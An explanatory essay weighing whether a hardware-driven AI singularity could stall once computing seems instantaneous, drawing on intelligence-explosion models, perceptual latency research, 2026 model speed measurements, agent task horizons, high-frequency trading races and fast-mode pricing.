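# Whether a hardware-limited AI singularity is plausible once computing seems instantaneous

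## What is a hardware-limited singularity, and why might instant computing rule it out?

A hardware-limited singularity is a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence whose pace depends on the amount and speed of computing hardware, not on undiscovered software ideas. It is part of a longer debate about the technological singularity, loosely defined as a time when machines improve themselves too quickly for people to follow or steer the process. Some participants in that debate expect faster hardware to carry the growth far past the human level. One objection is that computers already respond to many requests before a person can notice any wait, and making a machine faster seems to change nothing once it seems instantaneous.

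### From intelligence explosion to speed explosion

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities could design a machine better than itself, because designing machines is one of those activities. The new machine could then design a better one still, and Good called the resulting runaway improvement an "intelligence explosion".

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires each machine to be more intelligent than the last, but it doesn't depend on chip speed. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) named a related idea the "speed explosion", in which computing speed grows rapidly whether or not intelligence does. Either explosion could in principle happen without the other.

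The AI researcher Solomonoff (1985) put a version of the idea into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing was halving every four years and that the rate of this decline depends on how many computer scientists are working. Once machines can do a computer scientist's job, money can buy artificial researchers who make computing cheaper, which in turn makes the next artificial researchers cheaper.

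Let *c* stand for the size of the research community, people and machines together, where 1 is the size of the human community. Let *x* stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and *R* for the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

*dc/dt* = *Rx*  and  *d*(ln *x*)/*dt* = *Ac*

In words, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines, and the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. The constant *A* is (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, which reproduces the four-year doubling for a community that stays at its human size. Together the two equations give

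*dc/dt* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2

and the square makes the growth explosive. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially and is finite on every date. A quantity that grows in proportion to the square of its size passes every finite level before some fixed date. That is singular growth, a singularity in the mathematician's sense.

Lower spending delays the date, but less than proportionally. If a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, as much capacity as the whole human community (*R* = 1), Solomonoff's equations reach infinity in 4.62 years. A tenth of that spending gives 11.11 years and a hundredth gives 21.51. Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and would cost $100 million forty years later, when $10 million a year would be enough for the 11-year case. Solomonoff forecast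 growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, but did not believe in the infinity itself. Infinities in science usually mark where the equations fail, and the doubtful part here was the endless fall in cost, which had so far needed one radically new technology after another, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits.

A shorter and more famous version appeared on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change. The economist Robin Hanson had pointed out there that the task of getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that smartness need not come into it. Yudkowsky, who later founded a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, started from Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles roughly every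 two years. Those are two years of work by human engineers. Suppose that AI programs of human ability take over the engineering, and that each doubling still costs two years of work as the researchers experience it, or two "subjective years". When their computers run twice as fast, the programs get through two subjective years in one calendar year. The first doubling therefore takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, then three months, and so on:

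2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After *n* doublings, the elapsed time is 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years and speed has risen 2ⁿ-fold. Ten doublings make the researchers about a thousand times faster with about a day and a half left before the four-year limit, and twenty make them about a million times faster with about two minutes left. The total time is finite even if the first doubling doesn't take two years, because the whole series always takes twice as long as its first doubling. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, which also separates growth in speed from growth in intelligence, Hutter (2012) argues that if this reasoning holds, Moore's law implies its own breakdown through a huge acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect.

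Chalmers shows how the speed and intelligence explosions could combine. If each doubling of speed also brought a 10 per cent gain in intelligence, both would pass every finite level within the same four years, unless physical limits stopped them first.

The weak point is the assumption that each doubling will always take two subjective years, and readers of the list found it within a day. Hanson (1996) answered that computer power is not smartness, and asked for an argument that power really would double on that schedule. William Kitchen (1996), another subscriber, granted that speed alone would be enough if the machines began at human level, but thought the schedule rested on a misreading of history. He argued that compilers, circuit simulators and layout software already made human engineers faster, that each generation of computers improved those tools, and that the number of engineers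 had grown, yet all this had only kept the doubling time roughly steady. He expected the doubling time to remain constant, though perhaps at a shorter length, which would mean exponential growth that does not become infinite at any date. More generally, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research organisation Forethought, finds that growth cannot be singular unless the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes, rapidly approaches zero.

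Yudkowsky did not keep defending the series. Chalmers notes that the essay explaining it is now labeled "obsolete". On a personal website, Yudkowsky describes a singularity that "has little to do with Moore's Law". But the argument is still the plainest account of how runaway hardware progress might occur without cleverer designs for minds.

### When hardware sets the pace

Both versions assume that human-level AI already exists. The term "hardware-limited" comes from a dispute over whether faster hardware would bring it about. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a forecast it attributes to Solomonoff, Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge. They predict that cheap computers will exceed the power of the human brain within a few decades and that software of human ability will probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably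 exist before 2060.

The step from cheap hardware to good software drew most of the criticism. Sandberg (2010) concedes in *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of the pair's talk, that this link is weak in many domains. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. Sandberg attributes this to serial bottlenecks in research. Important algorithms are rare, an experiment must finish before anyone can build on its result, and ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand working for ten.

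Shulman and Sandberg then asked what each side of the dispute should expect next. If the optimists about software are right, programs of human ability will arrive as soon as computers are powerful enough to run them. The first such program will need about the largest machine its builders can afford, so they will have little left over for running a second copy or running the first one faster. In this hardware-limited case, the AI can contribute more to research only as hardware improves, so the explosion starts at the pace of Moore's law or its successor.

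If the pessimists are right, hardware will keep improving for years before anyone has the missing ideas. By then, the world's computers will be able to run far more than one human-level AI, so the explosion can be abrupt. This is the software-limited case, and the spare computing power is called a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software is developed.

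The number of human-level AIs a project can run at first depends heavily on when the software is ready. Suppose that running one such AI takes the project's entire budget in a certain year, and that the same budget buys twice as much computing every two years. If the software is ready that year, the project runs one AI at first and two AIs two years later. If the software takes another twenty years, the project can run about a thousand on the first day.

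A hardware overhang could be used to run an AI faster rather than to run more copies. Salamon (2011) stressed serial speed, arguing that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available when the software is ready may be able to run an AI far faster than a human thinks. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes both points, describing a "glut of hardware" that could run many AIs and run them quickly.

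Sandberg concluded that a late but smooth singularity is hard to argue for coherently. He worried more about a sudden one, because it would leave society little time to prepare or to make the machines safe. The claim that a hardware-limited singularity would be smooth applies to its beginning. Moore's law has so far reflected the work of human engineers with their tools, and if AIs took over chip design, the pace of hardware improvement could change. Progress would then follow Yudkowsky's series or Kitchen's steadier curve.

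An explosion might also be hardware-limited in a different sense, that hardware determines where it stops. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines an argument that treats researchers and computing power as inputs that cannot fully replace each other. With one plausible-looking setting of the argument's formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. Software could still set off such growth suddenly, and hardware would only limit how far it went. Hutter places the limit much further away. A fixed quantity of matter can become a better and better computer until it is the best computer physics allows, and after that, growth requires more matter.

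Shulman and Sandberg's distinction concerns the pace of an explosion and does not address whether it has a ceiling. The objection from instant computing proposes a ceiling for a hardware-driven explosion. This ceiling depends on human perception and might be well below any limit imposed by chips or matter.

### Latency, throughput and serial speed

A computer can be "fast" in several senses, which a launderette can illustrate. A load of washing needs thirty minutes in a washer and then forty in a dryer. If a customer first waits twenty minutes for a free washer, the latency, or time between a request and its answer, is ninety minutes. Throughput is the total work done per unit of time, including work done in parallel, which here is the number of loads the whole shop finishes in a day. Serial speed is how fast the shop can carry out steps that must follow one another, as drying must follow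 washing. If the owner buys ten more washers and ten more dryers, throughput rises and the queue disappears, but each load still takes seventy minutes unless the machines themselves wash and dry faster.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have much the same structure. A model typically writes one token (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. An operator can serve more users by adding chips, but one user's wait for a long answer depends mostly on how quickly the model produces each successive token.

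A person at a keyboard notices latency, but Solomonoff's equations are mainly about throughput, since thousands of artificial scientists can work in parallel. Yudkowsky's series is about serial speed, because every researcher in it has to think faster.

### The objection in numbered form

The objection from instant computing is an informal argument and appears to have no canonical statement. A reconstruction might go like this:

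1. Below some delay, people cannot tell a faster response from a slower one.
2. Speed beyond that point is worth nothing to the people who use the computer.
3. So improvements in hardware beyond that point have no effect that matters.
4. Specialised chips can bring AI to that point.
5. So an explosion driven by hardware levels off there.

The delay in premise 1 is the perceptual threshold, which experiments on human subjects can measure. Premise 2 moves from what people notice to what they have reason to want. The closest published claim is an aside in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Gwern considers a programming task that a language model on fast specialised hardware finishes in 1,500 milliseconds, guesses that engineers could cut the time to about 10 milliseconds, and doubts that anybody would ever need complicated programs so quickly. But Gwern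 does not support the wider objection. The same essay discusses very fast machines at length because an AI no cleverer than a person might still think much faster.

Step 3 follows from the first two premises only with the unstated premise that hardware matters only through what human users get out of it. Anyone who defends the objection against Yudkowsky has to defend that premise, because the series gives the extra speed to AI researchers and doesn't mention human users.

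A recent example of premise 4 is the fixed-weight chip, which permanently holds the numbers that define one AI model in its circuits. In February 2026 the Canadian startup Taalas announced such a chip for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from July 2024. In *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, the software developer Willison (2026) decided against posting a video of it because it would have looked like a screenshot. At 17,000 tokens a second, the model produces nearly 13,000 words a second and writes a 300-word answer in about a fortieth of a second.

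The conclusion could mean that chips stop getting faster once AI seems instantaneous, perhaps because customers will no longer pay for the improvement. It could also mean that chips keep getting faster but the extra speed makes no difference to anyone.

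## When does a computer seem instantaneous to a person?

The objection's first premise is true. Below some delay, people cannot tell a faster response from a slower one, but that delay depends on what they are doing. It is around a tenth of a second for a mouse click and can be a few thousandths of a second for an object that follows a fingertip. People ask AI for anything from a one-line answer to days of programming, so the same machine can seem instantaneous when it answers a short question and painfully slow when it writes a large program.

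### Three limits from usability research

The best-known figures go back to *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (Miller, 1968). Miller, who worked at IBM, thought people could not settle the controversy over acceptable response times until they specified what the computer was responding to. The paper therefore lists different kinds of action at a terminal and sets a limit for each. A key press should produce some feedback within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The next page of a text should appear within a second, because a longer delay intrudes on the reader's train of thought. Waiting more than 15 seconds for an answer can reduce a busy person's motivation to work at all. These limits were informed guesses, which Miller hoped others would test.

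*The Information Visualizer* (Card, Robertson and Mackinlay, 1991) gives a psychological basis for three similar numbers. People tend to perceive two events less than about 0.1 seconds apart as one. A second is roughly how long someone can stay silent in a conversation before the silence needs explaining. Ten seconds is a typical time for one small, self-contained task, such as making a single correction to a manuscript.

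The usability consultant Nielsen drew three limits from this material in a 1993 book and has not changed them since. Up to 0.1 seconds, the system seems to react instantaneously. Up to 1 second, users notice the delay but keep their train of thought. After 10 seconds, their attention wanders, and the program should show its progress. According to Nielsen's site UX Tigers, responses within the first limit seem instantaneous because users feel that they, not the computer, produced the result.

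People have repeated the 100-millisecond rule far more often than they have tested it. A sceptical literature review in the Web Performance Calendar, a collection of articles for web developers, traced the citations and kept arriving at the same two works, Miller's and Nielsen's. Forch and colleagues (2017) tested it directly by measuring the shortest delay each participant could detect when using a mouse. The results ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds, with a mean of 65 and a median of 54. Most participants would therefore have noticed a 100-millisecond delay, but a tenth of a second is still a fairly good rough estimate for mouse use.

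The delay people can detect also differs from the pace they prefer. In a 1984 review of experiments, the computer scientist Shneiderman found that frequent users preferred responses within a second for most tasks, which is ten times Nielsen's limit for seeming instantaneous. Users also adopted the system's pace, and they made more errors when it responded too quickly or too slowly.

### Much lower limits for touch and virtual reality

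A delay of a tenth of a second is far too long when the computer has to keep up with a moving hand. If a finger drags a picture across a screen at half a metre a second, that delay leaves the picture five centimetres behind. The user can see the delay as a gap, so they don't have to judge a length of time.

*Designing for Low-Latency Direct-Touch Input* (Ng, Lepinski and colleagues, 2012) describes a touch display that could respond in about one millisecond, when ordinary touch systems took 50 to 200. People could still see improvements well below 10 milliseconds. Experimenters usually find the smallest difference people can notice by asking them which of two delays is shorter, then narrowing the gap until the answers are little better than guesses.

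*How Much Faster is Fast Enough?* (Deber, Jota and colleagues, 2015) compared several kinds of action using the same set-up. The average threshold was about 11 milliseconds when participants dragged an object directly under a finger and 69 milliseconds when they tapped the screen. With a separate touchpad, the thresholds rose to 55 milliseconds for dragging and 96 for tapping. The last figure is very close to Nielsen's limit, which suggests that the limit suits buttons and menus in particular.

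The shortest delay people notice also depends on the task. Annett, Ng and colleagues (2014) found in *How Low Should We Go?* that people writing or sketching with a stylus noticed delays only when they reached about 50 milliseconds, whereas people making simpler movements in earlier tests noticed delays of 2 to 7 milliseconds. In virtual reality, the picture must shift as the wearer's head turns, or the scene seems to move. Mania, Adelstein and colleagues (2004) found that trained observers could detect differences of about 15 milliseconds or less in the delay between the head turning and the picture shifting, whether the scene was simple or elaborate.

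How short a delay must be to seem instantaneous depends on the task. For a typed question to a chatbot, the figures for clicks and taps are the nearest guide. An AI that generated a virtual world as its user looked around would have to respond several times faster.

### How fast people read and act

People notice that an answer has arrived much faster than they can read it. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with more than 18,000 participants and found that adults silently read English at an average of 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. At three quarters of a word per token, the non-fiction speed is about 5 tokens a second.

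People can take in pictures faster than text. UX Tigers cites a finding that people can tell more attractive web pages from less attractive ones after seeing them for 50 milliseconds, though this first impression involves far less than knowing what is written on them.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) covers what people put out as well as what they take in, and estimates the rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The paper works out how many possibilities a person's actions distinguish, converts that number to bits and divides by the time taken. For example, a fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

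Another example is solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A champion studies the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, and so absorbs about 12 bits a second. Other tasks in the paper gave results from a few bits to a few tens of bits a second, so the figure of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

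Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025) objected in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* that tasks of this kind count a person's deliberate choices but leave out the information the nervous system handles in controlling the body, much of it unconsciously. This is a serious objection to a claim about the whole brain, but it matters less here because typing a request and reading the reply are the sort of deliberate behaviour the estimate describes.

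The method used to estimate the typist's output gives roughly 4 bits per token. A model that writes 50 tokens a second therefore produces about 200 bits a second, twenty times Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second for a person. The typist, working at 120 words a minute, produces fewer than 3 tokens a second.

### How fast leading models answer late in 2026

In early November 2026, the *LLM Leaderboard* from the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed Claude Opus 5.5 writing 94 tokens a second, Gemini 4 Carbon 89 and GPT-6 Astra 67, each at its most thorough setting. All three wrote at least twelve times as fast as an average adult reads.

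Gemini, GPT-6 Astra and Claude did not seem instantaneous, because each spent minutes reasoning before it began to answer. These models reason by writing tokens that are not part of the final answer, while the user waits. The wait was about two and a half minutes for Gemini, nearly six for GPT-6 Astra and more than ten for Claude. After that, 500 tokens of the answer took only five to eight seconds.

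The delay before GPT-6 Astra answers depends heavily on how much it reasons. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of later November measurements, lists a wait of 3 seconds at the lowest reasoning setting and 200 seconds at the highest. Writing speed stayed between 45 and 49 tokens a second at every setting. The firm now counts the initial wait when it calculates speed, so these speeds are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Across the firm's tests, the highest setting used about five times as many tokens as the lowest and raised the model's score on the firm's intelligence index from 43 to 57.

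Some services are much faster. Celeris-1 wrote 1,581 tokens a second on the early November leaderboard and delivered 500 tokens in 0.9 seconds, including a 0.58-second wait for the first token. Customers can also pay double the usual price to run Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model, 2.5 times faster, according to Zvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

In the firm's mid-November comparison, the shortest wait for an answer to begin was 0.2 seconds, from a small model called Tiny Aya Global, so none of the services met the strict 0.1-second limit for seeming instantaneous. Several met the 1-second limit, which is probably close enough for most people when the reply is short. The reply doesn't have to be complete by then, because chatbots usually display text as the model writes it, and a model writing 50 tokens a second produces it much faster than people read.

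### Short answers and long jobs

A 500-word answer is about 670 tokens. The table shows how long it takes to write one at 50 tokens a second, a typical speed for a leading model, and at 17,000 tokens a second, the speed of the Taalas chip. These times exclude network delays.

| Job | Tokens | At 50 tokens a second | At 17,000 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-word answer | 670 | 13 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
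| The same answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning | 10,670 | 3.6 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| Long run by an AI agent | 10 million | 56 hours | 10 minutes |

At the higher speed, the plain answer is complete before a person could notice a delay, though reading it still takes about two minutes. Even with the reasoning added, the wait falls within Nielsen's 1-second limit. The last job, an AI agent's run, still doesn't seem instantaneous. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. If its run takes 10 million tokens, the faster machine cuts the wait from more than two days to about ten minutes.

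A perceptual threshold therefore limits how large a job can be and still seem instantaneous, more than it sets a target for hardware. In a tenth of a second, a machine generating 17,000 tokens a second can finish 1,700 tokens, or nearly 1,300 words, while a machine generating 50 tokens a second can finish 5. To complete the 10-million-token run in that time, a machine would have to generate 100 million tokens a second, almost 6,000 times the speed of the Taalas chip.

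Long jobs are also becoming more common, because models can do more of them. The standard measure is the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. METR records or estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

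A 27-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a model's work by how long a person would need to do it. The model itself may take much more or much less time, so its running time has to be measured separately. In late November, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5.2 at 41.5 minutes per task on the firm's own tests, at the most thorough setting. OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, down from about 75 for an earlier model. These tasks differ from METR's, so dividing the 27-hour horizon by either running time would not show how much faster a model is than a person.

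The horizon is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

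Success on checkable tasks may not carry over to ordinary work, either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Tasks that require judgment are even harder for models. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

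Even so, OpenAI's success rates had been only 23 and 13 per cent in March, so models are becoming able to do longer jobs outside METR's tests too. The 17,000-token machine is 340 times as fast as the 50-token one. If the number of tokens in a job grew in proportion to METR's horizons, which is only a guess, the longest jobs would grow 340-fold in about two and a half years, and people using the faster machine would wait as long for them as before.

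## Does more speed stop mattering once people cannot notice it?

The objection's second premise is that users gain nothing from speed they cannot notice. This is nearly true when one person asks for one answer and reads it at leisure, but it is false when a rival might act first, when the result has to arrive before some other event, or when a program needs the answer for the next of many steps.

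### Products that are fast enough

Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* gives an example that fits the premise well. People take minutes to plan a car trip, and by the 1990s a computer could plan the route about as quickly. Once navigation systems took less than a minute, they were good enough, and more speed was only a convenience. A mouse click seems instantaneous if the response takes a tenth of a second, and a minute is 600 times as long, so people can stop needing more speed while they would still easily notice it.

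In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), the business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that manufacturers often improve a product faster than their customers' needs grow. Eventually the product does more than most customers can use, which Christensen called performance oversupply, and those customers stop paying extra for more of the same improvement and choose by reliability, convenience or price instead. His main example was the disk drive. By the late 1980s the larger drives held more data than a typical desktop computer needed, and computer makers switched to smaller drives even though each megabyte on them cost more.

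A writer at the electronics site Hackaday felt much the same about computers in April 2026. A new iPhone can do about a thousand times as many calculations a second as a Cray-2, a supercomputer of the 1980s, but the writer's fastest machine was a laptop from 2011, and it was more than enough. One commenter estimated the most that a computer could usefully show a person. If the eyes take in 600 million points, 300 times a second, with 32 bits of colour for each point, the limit is 5.76 trillion bits a second. Those inputs are rough, but some such limit must exist. Another reader replied that this limit applies only to what a computer displays. A computer that helps someone think has no such limit, because the computing it needs depends on what the person is trying to do.

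Gwern's doubt is harder to answer because it concerns programming, where people still wait a long time for AI. Gwern lists ways to cut a 1,500-millisecond programming task to perhaps 10 milliseconds. Engineers could design a programming language in which a whole program takes only a few tokens. They could run several short lines of reasoning in parallel and keep the best. While a user was still thinking about a question, the model could prepare a reply to each likely answer. At 10 milliseconds, a computer could write and run a custom program before a message could cross a network and return. It is hard to think of anyone who would need it sooner. But the doubt applies only to the last step, from tens of milliseconds to a few, and only to a single program.

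### People do not always prefer the quickest answer

Recent experiments with AI assistants give the premise some further support. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to do three short writing or advice tasks with a chatbot. The chatbot began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and then wrote at the same speed for everyone. The delay made no measurable difference to how many requests people sent or how often they copied the replies.

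The delay did affect their opinion of the replies. Unexpectedly, people who waited only 2 seconds rated them least thoughtful, at 5.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. The 2-second group also found the replies slightly less useful than the 9-second group did. The same model wrote all the replies, but many participants took the pause as a sign that the AI was thinking. About a fifth of those who waited 20 seconds each time said afterwards that they had noticed no delay, so people at work can overlook a wait far longer than the ones they detect in a laboratory.

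People are less patient in spoken conversation, where the usual gap between speakers is under a second. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues had people talk to virtual reality characters that answered after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Longer delays made the experience worse, especially beyond 4 seconds. The characters seemed quicker if they touched their chins and murmured "Hmm, let's see...", but a loading icon made no significant difference. Earlier studies that the paper reviews found that people in text chats prefer a short delay to none, because it seems more realistic.

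Neither experiment tested delays too short to notice, since the shortest delay in either was 1.5 seconds. Small delays can also make people's work worse. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment with interactive charts in which an extra half-second after each action led people to explore less of the data and make fewer or poorer observations about it.

Even when users prefer a pause, a faster model can use it to reason more. If users are happy to wait 9 seconds, a model that writes 50 tokens a second can produce 450 tokens of reasoning in that time, and one that writes 17,000 a second can produce 153,000. The wait would be the same, but users might notice a better answer. The experiments held the quality of the replies constant, so they did not measure how much people would value the extra reasoning.

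### What speed is worth apart from a shorter wait

Under Premise 2, speed is valuable because it spares people a wait. Sandberg identifies several other benefits of speed, and human perception limits few of them.

The most ordinary benefit of speed that people cannot notice is greater output. If a chip handles requests one at a time and takes 10 milliseconds for each instead of 100, it can serve ten times as many people in an hour. Customers cannot feel the change, but each answer costs less to produce, and they do notice prices. Demand limits this benefit. If the extra supply is large enough to push the price down, the value of the output grows more slowly than the output.

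Of the benefits of faster computing, saving people time is the one that most clearly stops mattering once they cannot notice the delay. Cutting a delay from 100 milliseconds to 10 saves 90 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to use. Even someone who makes a thousand requests a day would save only a minute and a half.

Speed also matters when one event has to happen before another. A car's airbag controller has to decide whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash. In Japan, earthquake detectors stop trains before the damaging wave arrives. In both cases, as with the route planner, some speed is good enough, but it depends on the crash or the earthquake, not on what passengers can perceive. Dedicated electronics could already make the airbag decision in time in the early 1970s, and Sandberg notes that the extra speed since then has mostly been used to make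 the decision more sophisticated.

Something similar happens when a computer controls a moving object. A helmsman who reacts too slowly to a boat's drift overshoots and has to correct again, so the boat sways from side to side. A helmsman who reacts quickly enough keeps the boat on course. A small gain in speed can therefore turn a useless controller into a good one, though the speed needed depends on the boat.

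Other results are valuable only if they arrive in time. A weather forecast that would be valuable after a few hours of calculation is useless if it takes years. Even a tenfold speed-up that lets computers break a code in 50 years instead of 500 is useless if the secret it protects will leak or stop mattering within ten. Whether people notice a speed-up is a poor guide to its value, because they can miss one that saves their lives and easily notice one that does them no good.

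### Races that microseconds decide

Competition can make speed valuable at any scale, because a competitor only needs to be faster than the others. The best measurements of this effect come from high-frequency trading, where computers buy and sell shares without a person approving each trade.

Suppose a contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, suddenly rises in price in Chicago. Offers to sell closely related investments elsewhere are now too cheap, and whoever accepts one first will probably make a profit. Meanwhile, the trader who made the offer is trying to cancel it. Everyone has the same information, so the outcome depends almost entirely on speed. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

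Ordinary market records do not show who lost such a race, because they omit orders that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, instead used the messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other, which include the failed attempts. Their data covered the companies in the FTSE 350 index in the autumn of 2015. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* puts the sample at 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days.

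For each of the 100 largest companies, there were on average 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, which is at least ten thousand times shorter than the tenth of a second in Nielsen's limit. The margins were so narrow that in about 4 per cent of races the winning message reached the exchange slightly after a losing one, and won only because of small random variations in the exchange's computers.

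An average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth proved unprofitable within a second. But about 22 per cent of all trading in those 100 companies took place in races, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races. Extrapolating from London, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

Much of this money changes hands without making anyone else better off. Traders who might lose a race protect themselves by offering worse prices to everybody, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 per cent. An exchange could end them by collecting orders for a short interval and processing them together, so that arriving a microsecond earlier no longer helped. Such speed may well have no value to society, but that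 doesn't make premise 2 true, because a firm that keeps losing by 5 microseconds has a strong reason to buy faster hardware. Sandberg adds that when the fastest competitor takes nearly everything, firms may spend more on speed than would otherwise make sense, to drive slower rivals out.

Gwern gives examples from outside finance. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by watching its opponent's fingers and choosing the winning shape during the throw, and the opponent loses whether or not they can perceive this advantage. In the strategy game StarCraft, programs such as DeepMind's AlphaStar can beat people by controlling individual units faster, and researchers have handicapped them to make the contest more interesting. A virus has no intelligence, but it can reproduce faster than its victims respond. Gwern's explanation is that speed, precision and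 intelligence can partly replace one another in a controller. This substitution has limits, and a somewhat cleverer robot hand could make up for a lot of lost speed.

### When the user is another program

The premise also assumes that someone is waiting for each response. An AI agent may call a model many times before a person sees any result, choosing each step based on the previous one.

Suppose a job requires 1,000 calls, each depending on the answer to the one before, and nothing else in the job takes long. The job takes 100 seconds at 100 milliseconds a call and 1 second at 1 millisecond a call. A user would barely notice the difference on a single call but would immediately notice it on the whole job.

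| Time per call | 1 call | 1,000 calls in sequence | 1,000,000 calls in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds | 28 hours |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.01 seconds | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 1 millisecond | 0.001 seconds | 1 second | 17 minutes |

A chain of *n* calls that take *d* seconds each takes *nd* seconds. For the chain to finish within a threshold of *T* seconds, each call can take at most *T*/*n* seconds. If *T* is a tenth of a second, the limit per call is 0.1 milliseconds for a chain of 1,000 calls and 0.1 microseconds for a chain of a million.

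The same arithmetic explains why the participants in the chatbot experiment could be relaxed about delays. They sent five or six requests each, so a delay of 20 seconds instead of 2 added less than two minutes to their total wait. With the same delay, a program that made 1,000 requests in sequence would take five hours longer.

Extra machines could substitute for faster ones if the calls did not depend on one another. A thousand machines could make 1,000 independent calls at once and finish in 100 milliseconds. Most large jobs have some steps that can run side by side and some that can't. Sandberg gives the example of adding up a list of numbers. One processor needs about a thousand steps to add a thousand numbers. A thousand processors can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Adding more processors doesn't reduce the number of rounds, and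 only a higher serial speed will shorten each one.

Programs already wait for other programs on a large scale. Anthropic reports on its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* that in tests the model coordinated hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand, on engineering work lasting days. Each subagent is an AI agent that takes on part of the job. Running so many at once is mostly a matter of throughput, but the lead agent still has to wait whenever its next decision depends on what they find.

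People may also account for a smaller share of computer use as machines speed up. The slowest participant in an exchange sets its pace, and Sandberg suggests that this gives fast systems an incentive to deal mostly with one another rather than with people. If so, a limit based on human perception would apply to less and less of what computers do.

### What customers pay for faster models

In 2026, AI companies began to sell the same leading model at different speeds, which shows what they charge for speed alone. Willison (2026) gives the first price in *Claude*, posted the day Anthropic launched its "fast mode" in February. Running Claude Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times faster cost six times the usual rate, or $150 instead of $25 per million tokens of output, after a short introductory discount.

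The price soon fell, and by June Anthropic charged $50 for the newer Opus 4.8 in fast mode. In November, the more capable Claude Fable 5.2 cost $80 in fast mode and $40 at standard speed, so fast mode had gone from six times the standard price to twice.

Suppose a job produces a million tokens and the model normally writes 50 a second. The job takes about five and a half hours at standard speed and two and a quarter in fast mode. Excluding the charge for input, fast mode adds $40 to the price of the job with Fable 5.2, or about $12 for each hour saved. At February's rates it added $125, or about $38 an hour. Both hourly figures are less than an American company usually pays for an hour of a programmer's time, so fast mode could be worth buying whenever a programmer would otherwise sit idle.

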